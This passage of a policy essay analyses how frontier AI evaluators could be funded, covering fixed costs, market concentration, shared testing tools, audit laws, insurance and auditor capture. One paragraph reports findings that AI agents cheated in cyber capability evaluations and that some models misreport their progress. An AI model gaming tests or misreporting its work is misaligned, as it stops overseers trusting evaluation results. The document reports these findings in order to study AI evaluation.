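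It is less clear that a developer would have a use for six evaluations. One that releases two major models a year might buy a full evaluation of each, and the evaluator would have to sell tests of updates, safeguards and internal systems to make up the rest.

The evaluator might also lack the time to complete enough audits. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at their lowest assurance level to take between a few weeks and a small number of months. Ten teams that each spend two months on an audit can complete 60 a year if they have no gaps between audits. At the next level, an audit takes months at least. If it took four, the same teams could complete only 30 a year, and the evaluator would need a margin of £2 million on each. Deeper audits therefore don't make the evaluator easier to fund unless customers will pay in proportion to the extra time.

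### Why one or two suppliers would dominate

If a second evaluator enters with the same fixed costs and takes half the work, each firm sells 30 engagements and needs a margin of £2 million on each. The break-even price therefore rises from £1.2 million to £2.2 million, even though competition normally pushes prices down. Together the two firms spend £120 million a year on fixed costs to do what one firm could do for £60 million.

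Customers may still pay less for a time. Once an evaluator has hired its staff and built its tests, it does better to accept any price above the £200,000 direct cost than to leave its team idle. Two evaluators bidding for the same contract could push the price down towards that figure, and neither would recover its fixed costs. Eventually one would leave the market or they would merge.

The surviving firm would have no rival, but its power to set prices would depend on whether evaluation was mandatory. If the law required developers to be evaluated, the firm could charge a great deal, and a regulator might have to cap its fees. If evaluation stayed voluntary, developers would have more bargaining power. With ten developers each buying six engagements, the withdrawal of one would cut the firm's income by a tenth, leaving a £6 million shortfall in a budget with no reserve. If five developers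 supplied the same total income, the shortfall would be £12 million.

Brundage and colleagues mention that other industries consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. They doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below such limits and suggest that a higher one might be necessary. A firm could also reduce a client's share by taking on other work, such as the chatbot checks described above. Income from that work would help pay for shared staff and offices, but would hardly help pay for bioweapons tests.

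Specialisation could help more firms stay in business. An evaluator that only tests for deceptive behaviour has a smaller fixed cost than one that tests for every risk, and Brundage and colleagues envisage a lead auditor that subcontracts to such specialists. But a field with five specialists may have only one supplier for each risk, so developers could still have no choice of supplier, and the loss of one specialist would leave a risk that no one evaluates.

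### What shared tools save

There is good evidence that shared tools lower the cost of entry for evaluators. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free, open-source toolkit for setting up tests, running them and scoring the results. According to AISI, a companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research dropped its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing features that would have taken it months to build, and METR has built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect.

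However, the toolkit covers only part of the work. When AISI released a guide to its wider engineering methods in June 2026, it noted that evaluators also need computers to host models, a secure place to run untrusted code and a way to manage calls to model providers. It added that every serious team had been building much of this from scratch. The guide should reduce that duplication, but someone still has to buy and run the equipment. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific tests built on Inspect, needed extra software because Inspect recorded model usage but did not convert it into comparable dollar costs, and had no tools for combining benchmarks into a single ranking.

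AISI also pays for Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the industry standard and significantly lower costs for new firms, but only with sustained government support. A private evaluator that uses it shifts some of its fixed costs to AISI. That may be a sensible use of public money, but it means the firm isn't covering its full cost, and a cut to AISI's budget could raise costs even for evaluators that receive no grant.

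Sharing the tests themselves is riskier than sharing the software, because the more people see a test, the more likely its questions are to end up in training data. Three evaluators that jointly bought the £12 million suite would each pay £4 million. If the suite still lasted three years, each firm's yearly cost would fall from £4 million to £1.3 million. But if sharing cut the suite's life to one year, each firm would pay £4 million a year, the same as for a private suite that lasts three years.

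Evaluators could also share results. Hugging Face says that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay to run overlapping tests on the same models. It argues that reusing each result from the most expensive benchmarks just once would save more than all technical methods of shortening tests combined. But an evaluator that relies on fees can't sell results its customers already get for free.

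### Whether testing will get cheaper

Researchers have found ways to run simple question-and-answer tests with much less computation. Hugging Face describes work that cut the computation for HELM, a broad benchmark from 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times for tests in which an agent carries out a long task, and there is almost none when the agent must train a new model.

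These methods also suit rankings better than safety tests. The saving for agents comes from keeping only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This discards the tasks that almost no model could do, which are where a new dangerous ability would show up. Adaptive stopping avoids this problem. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents a method that leaves every question eligible, keeps running a test where the result is uncertain, and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains that Inspect can also skip further attempts at a question once a model has answered it consistently.

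Evaluations that bring out a model's true capabilities are also becoming longer and more expensive, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which introduces the software for Pilditch's method. One reason is that agents do better when they can use more computation. Evaluators usually cap it to keep tests affordable, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the caps changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models seem to improve. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained disproportionately, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. An evaluator that saves money with a low cap may therefore miss the ability it was looking for.

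Evaluation costs are rising even as AI prices fall, because frontier evaluators run the newest models on increasingly hard tasks. Cottier estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but that helps people who want last year's performance. Redwood Research calculates that a frontier model at its 50% time horizon costs roughly 3% of what a human would cost for the same task, and that this share hasn't increased as models have improved. The cost of a run therefore grows with the length of the task. An expert who earns $100 an hour would cost $1,600 for a 16-hour task, and the model would cost 3% of that, or $48. A hundred such tasks, with eight attempts at each, would cost about $38,000 per model. With 160-hour tasks, the total would be $384,000, which a price of £1.2 million could still cover, though it would no longer be a minor expense.

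The same 3% is also the best argument that automation could cut staff costs. If a model can do a task for a small fraction of a specialist's wage, an evaluator could use models to write tests, mark answers and search through records of what an agent did. Automated marking is already cheap. According to Hugging Face, marking for PaperBench costs about $66 a paper with a small model as the judge and about $830 with a stronger one.

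But a model at its 50% horizon fails half the time, and someone has to catch the failures. Evaluators also can't assume a pass is genuine, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that software bugs can distort scores, and that two models with similar pass rates may behave quite differently, for instance if one is more prone to misreport its progress. AISI has released tools to help people read transcripts, which can be very long. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some auditing costs but not others. Using a developer's own model to grade tests of that developer's models also raises a question of independence.

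Even large savings on staff might not lower the break-even point much. If automation cuts R by a quarter, from £56 million to £42 million, and the test suite still lasts three years, F falls to £46 million. At a margin of £1 million, the evaluator then needs 46 engagements instead of 60. But its rivals can use the same automation, and so can developers deciding whether to do the tests themselves. If this competition reduces the margin to £750,000, the evaluator needs 62 engagements.

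## Who can be brought to buy: laws, public purchasing and insurers

The ten or so frontier developers are unlikely to buy the 60 engagements a year that a frontier evaluator needs unless something pushes them. A legislature could require evaluation, a government could become a customer, or insurers could refuse to cover a developer that has not been inspected.

Some companies buy AI assurance without pressure from laws, public buyers or insurers. Britain's commercial market for it is worth about £1 billion a year, but the firms in it mostly do other kinds of work.

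### The market that Britain has measured

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the value of what they buy in).

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that DSIT calls in-house adopters. The 84 specialists together account for £0.36 billion, or about £4.3 million each on average, and most are small. A government study in 2023 found 17 specialists. DSIT takes the increase as a sign of rapid growth, and it probably is, though some of it may come from a more thorough search.

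The two official forecasts for the AI assurance market in 2035 are £6.53 billion, from DSIT's 2024 study, and £18.8 billion, from the UK government's roadmap of September 2025. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach the lower figure and about 30% to reach the higher one. The lower forecast assumes that the market keeps growing roughly as fast as it did in the previous five years, even with many of today's barriers in place. The higher one assumes that barriers to the widespread adoption of AI are addressed. Most of the higher figure therefore depends on how many businesses adopt AI, which assurance firms can't do much about.

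Neither forecast includes a figure for spending on frontier model evaluation, and there is little sign of such spending in the present market. According to DSIT, British suppliers sell consulting, training and help with procedures, along with technical tools for assessing AI systems. The specialists sell mainly to customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. In the accompanying research, 98% of businesses were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, which is a large part of what frontier evaluators do. Most buyers wanted to protect their reputations.

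DSIT did not count frontier evaluation separately. It also left out non-profits, so a British equivalent of METR would not appear in the figures. Brundage and colleagues estimated that there are a "few hundred" frontier specialists worldwide, and even 500 would equal only 4% of the British assurance workforce. A frontier evaluator could enter the larger assurance market, but it would mostly be selling other services.

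Demand may grow as buyers learn more. DSIT estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than the market's turnover, and attributed the gap partly to companies' poor understanding of AI risks and of the rules. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. Explaining the rules to the rest might bring in customers, but mostly for compliance work.

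The UK government concedes that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. Its roadmap announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop ways of identifying and addressing the risks of highly capable systems, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The fund may also pay for pilots at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, where assurance firms would try out their methods alongside new AI products. An earlier competition gave four teams a little over £500,000 in total for work on auditing bias, so the new fund is roughly twenty times larger, but it is less than a fifth of AISI's planned budget for a single year. The fund will pay firms to develop tests, but they will still have to find customers who buy those tests year after year.

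### What the law makes developers buy

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to buy an audit. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), from January 2028 each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's provisions on safety frameworks, which are the developer's own published protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The audit duty applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

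Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, the state does not choose the auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act, and other material it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

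The audit is narrow because it compares the developer's conduct with its own framework. A company that promised little could pass easily, and an auditor could do the job without testing a model. An accountancy firm with a few technical consultants might well win the contract. The act also creates some indirect demand for evaluation. In the Senate's version, the framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so if a developer commits to outside evaluations, the auditor will check whether it bought them.

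Illinois officials also see less than the auditor does. According to DLA Piper, they receive a copy that the developer has redacted, and the act gives them no explicit right to the full report. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. If an audit cost as much as the £1.2 million engagement in the earlier illustration, ignoring the duty once would be cheaper than obeying it. A large developer would probably comply anyway, to avoid bad publicity and a larger fine the next year.

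Such duties are hard to get through a legislature. New York's lawmakers passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies lobbied against the Illinois bill too, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. This is encouraging for evaluators, because two of their likeliest customers were willing to accept a duty to buy audits.

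California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors it will recognise as competent to assess AI risks. The signed text states that developers do not have to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An earlier version would have created a state commission and minimum standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed both, but still called the state's framework premature.

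SB 813 gives developers one reason to buy audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that it was audited under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This could be very valuable to a company that expects large lawsuits, but developers can't yet know how much weight judges and juries will give such audits.

AB 1405, the other California law, regulates the sellers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may offer audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules. The registration fee can't exceed the scheme's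 running costs. Registration may make buyers more confident, and may also give accountancy firms an advantage over small technical evaluators.

The EU's AI Act creates demand for evaluation itself by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators when they assess a model's risks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements.

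The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption gives governments a good argument for funding evaluators temporarily. Each competent evaluator that public money helps to establish makes it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one, which creates some demand for evaluators.

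### A voluntary promise, and a count

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The companies promised to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to put a board committee in charge. According to Business Standard, the accord appoints no common auditor, specifies no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves.

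The administration's AI task force has since met the signatories and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have some reason to keep a public promise to a president who regulates them and buys from them. But a signatory could keep the promise by hiring a firm to review its monitoring software for two weeks, and a later president might not care whether it hired an auditor.

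To estimate how much paid work this would create, suppose that ten developers fall under the Illinois act and sign the EU code, that each releases two major models a year, and that each of the accord's six signatories hires an outside evaluator once a year.

| Measure | What it asks for | Engagements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | One compliance audit for each large developer | 10 |
| EU code of practice | External evaluation of each major new model | 20 |
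| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator for each signatory | 6 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No compulsory purchase | 0 |

The total is 36, well short of the 60 that one frontier evaluator needs. Even 36 is generous, because the Illinois audits could go to firms that do no testing, and one engagement could serve several purposes. SB 813, for example, directs the California agency to let companies reuse audits they obtained for similar requirements, where practicable. This saves developers from paying for duplicate audits, but it also means new laws add less to evaluators' income than the number of laws suggests.

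Other governments may also create demand for audits. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would make large developers hire federally licensed verification organisations. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a scheme would be feasible there.

### Licensed private regulators

The federal draft resembles a proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would decide what outcomes they want from AI companies and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company the law covers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, develop the technology to check compliance and compete for customers. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away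 the licence of one whose clients fail to meet the required outcomes.

The idea is attractive as a way to fund evaluation because companies pay for the checking, so no finance ministry has to renew its budget. Private regulators can pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour can undercut its rivals and still make a profit, so it has a reason to invest in better tests.

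But competition needs several regulators, and a frontier evaluator's fixed costs are so high that ten developers could support only one or two. The scheme is much better suited to AI products that thousands of companies sell, such as software for screening job applicants or reading medical scans.

It also depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. This works for frequent harms: if one regulator's clients keep causing more misdiagnoses than another's, officials will notice and can act. But a catastrophe may not happen for years under either a lax regulator or a strict one, so their records would look the same. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and would need specialists able to repeat some of the tests. Governments would therefore still have to pay for a smaller version of the capacity they hoped to hand over. Companies may also choose the most lenient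 regulator, as they can whenever they pick their own examiner.

### What a weak duty produced in New York

A New York City law that took effect in 2023 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of hundreds of employers for these audits and notices. Very few of the employers had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit concluded that the law did not apply or simply ignored it. Wright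 and his co-authors call this "null compliance".

The result was bad for auditors as well as job applicants. A firm that had hired staff expecting a large compulsory market would have found that most of its potential customers could decide they didn't need an audit. Fines start at $500, far less than an audit is likely to cost.

Illinois has avoided the worst of this problem because it is hard to dispute whether a company's revenue exceeds $500 million, and so few companies build frontier models that a missing audit will be noticed. The weakness in Illinois is that developers may redact whatever they consider necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Outsiders will find a redaction as hard to question as New Yorkers find an employer's silence.

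### The government as a customer

A government can also create demand with its own purchases. A public health service that wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes has the same reason as a private hospital to check how often its summaries contain made-up details. If it pays an evaluator to do this, the evaluator gets income, a reference for other customers, and practice on a real system. techUK noted that a British procurement scheme already covers AI assurance, so public bodies have a way to buy it.

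Alternatively, a government can refuse to buy AI systems that no independent assessor has checked, and leave the supplier to pay for the check. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has largely worked this way. A company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies generally hires and pays an accredited outside assessor, although taxpayers probably bear part of the cost through higher prices.

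Purchasing rules like this can create demand beyond the public sector. Since 2014 the UK government has required many of its suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic certificate of computer security. Tens of thousands of organisations now obtain one each year, including some without government contracts that want to reassure private customers or meet an insurer's conditions. Supporters of AI assurance hope it will also find customers beyond government contractors.

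Frontier evaluations are neither cheap nor standardised, unlike Cyber Essentials, which a small company can prepare for in weeks. Public buyers also have less influence over frontier developers than over small suppliers. If a government accounts for 1% of a developer's sales, the developer may choose to lose the contract rather than give an outsider access to an unreleased model. Governments with large defence and intelligence budgets have more influence, as do groups of governments that agree on a common requirement.

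Public purchasing can also be a grant under another name. Suppose Northfield, the invented laboratory that lived on a £22 million government grant, gets a government contract for the same amount instead. Its money ratio rises from zero to 1.1 because its income no longer comes from a grant. But the same ministry is paying the same sum out of the same yearly budget vote, so Northfield is no safer from cuts.

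A government payment to an evaluator is a purchase, rather than a subsidy, if the government would pay the same amount even if the evaluator did not need the money. A real customer has a decision that depends on the result, and would buy the same test from a rival that charged less. If the going rate for a test is £800,000 and the ministry pays £1.2 million because the evaluator would otherwise close, £400,000 of the price is a subsidy. The subsidy may be justified, but calling it revenue hides how far the evaluator is from supporting itself.

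A useful test of public purchasing is whether private customers follow. If public bodies buy 40 of an evaluator's 60 engagements in its first year and 10 in its fifth, with private customers buying the rest, public purchasing has started a market. If public bodies still buy 40 in the fifth year, the evaluator has become a government contractor. It still depends on public money, though it may do valuable work, and a multi-year contract could protect it better than a yearly grant.

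### Why an insurer might pay for inspections

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. In 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It sent inspectors to examine the boilers it covered and paid for the inspections out of customers' premiums.

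The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a boiler has a 1% chance of exploding in a given year, an explosion leads to a claim of £50,000, and a yearly inspection cuts the chance to 0.4%. The expected claim falls from £500 to £200. An inspection that costs £200 therefore saves the insurer £300 and leaves it £100 better off. In general, an insurer gains from an inspection that costs c if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × M

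where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of an accident without and with the inspection, and M is what the insurer would have to pay after an accident. No government needs to contribute, and the inspector has little reason to flatter the boiler's owner, because the insurer employing him pays for his mistakes.

Fire insurers had a similar interest in electrical goods. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector in Chicago, used insurers' money to set up the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products and let those that passed carry its mark. Insurers and local inspectors came to look for the mark, so manufacturers wanted it, and the fees manufacturers paid eventually replaced the insurers' support. Governments hope for something close to this with AI, where a sponsor pays for the early years and companies then take over the cost because their customers expect the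 certificate.

Insurers alone did not make boilers safe. Owners could go without insurance, and explosions continued for decades. Massachusetts made boiler rules law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people, and other states followed. Those laws increased demand for qualified inspectors, many of whom worked for insurers.

### AI insurance so far

Insurers have responded to AI by withdrawing some coverage and selling new products. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion of AI-related claims from several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

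Excluding AI losses from general liability policies may help assurance firms. As long as a policy covers these losses without mentioning them, nobody prices the risk or checks how large it is. Once they are excluded, a company that wants protection has to buy it separately, and the insurer selling it will want to know what it is covering.

Several firms now sell insurance for AI systems. Munich Re, the German group that owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that also assesses AI models, began to offer a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system fails to perform as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

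These policies mainly concern losses to businesses that use AI, such as when a chatbot promises a customer a refund that the company never offered, or an agent deletes the wrong files. These losses are frequent enough to produce data and small enough for an insurer to pay, so the boiler mechanism has a good chance of working. It would support the firm that checks 60 chatbots a year, but it is much less likely to fund tests of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen.

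### Losses too large to insure

In the insurer's calculation, M is the damage or the policy limit, whichever is smaller. The two may be nearly equal for a boiler, but the damage from a catastrophe is far greater than the limit.

Suppose a frontier model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage, and a thorough evaluation would cut that chance to 0.1%. The evaluation would be worth £100 million a year to society. But if the developer's insurance policy pays out at most £200 million, it would save the insurer only £200,000 a year. At a price of £1.2 million, the evaluation would be well worth buying for the public, but the insurer would lose money by paying for it.

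A developer has no reason to buy cover for much more than it is worth, because it can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth £50 billion causes £100 billion of damage, its victims or the government bear at least half the loss. A law could require more cover, but insurers may be reluctant to sell it. They usually rely on accidents being independent, so that premiums from the many customers who don't claim pay for the losses of the few who do. If thousands of companies use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers also set prices from past claims, but there are none for an AI catastrophe, and data about last year's models may be of little use in pricing the risk from this year's.

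American insurers faced the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s. A 1957 government study estimated that a reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. The insurers pooled their resources but would provide only $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, less than 1% of that amount. Without more cover, companies were reluctant to build reactors.

Congress responded in the same year with the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance that was available, added $500 million of federal cover, and limited total liability for an accident to the sum of the two. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a requirement that every reactor operator contribute if an accident costs more than the private insurance covers. Private insurance now provides about $500 million of the roughly $16 billion total.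 If the damage exceeds that total, Congress has to decide who pays.

The Price-Anderson Act made nuclear power insurable by moving the worst losses away from insurers. Insurers still inspect plants, but their financial interest in preventing an accident stops at about $500 million, and a federal regulator does most of the checking. A similar law for AI would let frontier developers get insurance, and might speed up their work by capping their liability. It would not, by itself, make anyone pay for evaluations of the largest risks.

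For evaluators, the shared promise is the more useful part of the scheme. Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear utilities set up an institute, which they fund themselves, to inspect and rate all of them. Fear of losing public support and of stricter regulation probably mattered more to them than the shared liability did, but both gave them a reason to support inspections. To create a pool of $16 billion, ten AI developers would each have to pledge $1.6 billion. Each would then have a direct financial interest in having the other nine inspected.

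## What happens when the audited company pays

The Illinois act requires large frontier developers to pay for an audit but lets each developer choose its auditor. The White House accord and the EU's code of practice also leave the choice to the developer. None of these arrangements needs government funding, so having the audited company pay looks like the easiest way to make evaluation self-sustaining. But the auditor then needs the goodwill of the company it examines.

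### Why an auditor might go easy

An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client. Other companies may then avoid it too and hire an auditor known to be lenient. The lenient auditor can also charge less, because careless work is cheaper. An auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe, by asking a narrower question, accepting a weak explanation, or calling a serious fault minor.

Let R be the profit an auditor would lose by reporting honestly, K the profit it would lose if someone exposed a lenient report, and q the chance of exposure. Honesty pays only if

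qK > R

The frontier evaluator in the earlier illustration makes a margin of £6 million a year from each of ten developers. Over five years, one developer is worth £30 million to it and all ten are worth £300 million. If exposure for dishonesty would lose the evaluator all its clients, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 10%. For a firm with 60 equal clients the threshold is below 2%, provided that honesty about one client doesn't drive away the others. A frontier evaluator therefore needs closer supervision than a firm with many clients, but it will probably get less, because few outsiders can examine the same unreleased model.

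AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. A donor can replace a developer's fee and the free computing credits that developers often provide, but can't supply an unreleased model. A developer can therefore still put pressure on an evaluator that refuses its money, so R has to include the value of access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

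The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports, but nobody trusted the reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

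Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

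The colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, 59% of the colleges' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

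The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

These figures also show how much an outsider could learn from a passing result. The last row of the table gives the highest value consistent with the two rows above it.

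| All pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reported pass was genuine | at most 66% | at most 92% |

Under the old rules, someone who knew nothing about a plant could assume a 56% chance that a given reading was within the limit. An auditor's pass raised that to 66% at best, so the audit added very little information.

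About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

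The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or had the power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, but the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would pay into one.

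### What AI could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a body they don't control could set the fees and sign the contracts. Tech Policy Press proposes something similar, an AI Assessment Fund that starts with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. That would put some distance between a developer and its evaluator, but unlike the plants in Gujarat, the industry could still influence the fund or stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that.

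A public body could also assign an evaluator to each developer, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, though the assignment wouldn't have to be random. The developer couldn't then dismiss its evaluator for an unwelcome finding. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would at a frontier developer. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If high fixed costs leave only one or two frontier evaluators, the public body will have little or no choice.

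Re-checks work best when there are many results to check. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance that the colleges will re-measure at least one of them. At the same rate, an evaluator that goes easy on a developer's two major models in a year has only a 36% chance of a re-check. A regulator would need to re-check a much larger share of frontier evaluations, perhaps all of them, and each re-check would need a second expert team with the same access.

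It is also harder to tell who is right about a model. An engineering college can measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, but two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one gave it better instructions or more computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who thinks people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. A re-checker could still confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it reported and scored them correctly. Paying evaluators for accurate judgements about catastrophic risk would be much harder, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with.

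### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the big American agencies have earned most of their income from the companies and banks whose bonds they rate. By the 2000s, a few banks were bringing them large volumes of securities built from mortgages, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. After house prices fell, a national commission of inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

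An honest agency could also have misjudged the housing market, so the downgrades alone don't prove that payment biased the ratings. Better evidence comes from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues summarise. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In another study from the same year, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

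These studies are observational, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they come from a market more like that for frontier AI audits, with a few well-known examiners and some very large clients. Reforms after financial scandals have mostly restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to their clients, while still letting clients choose and pay them. In 2002 three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate their financial auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the requirement.

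### What AI evaluators take from developers

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Developers do give it free use of their models, which it describes as "significant free tokens". METR's funders include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is about seven times the American centre's yearly allocation, though the commitments may cover several years.

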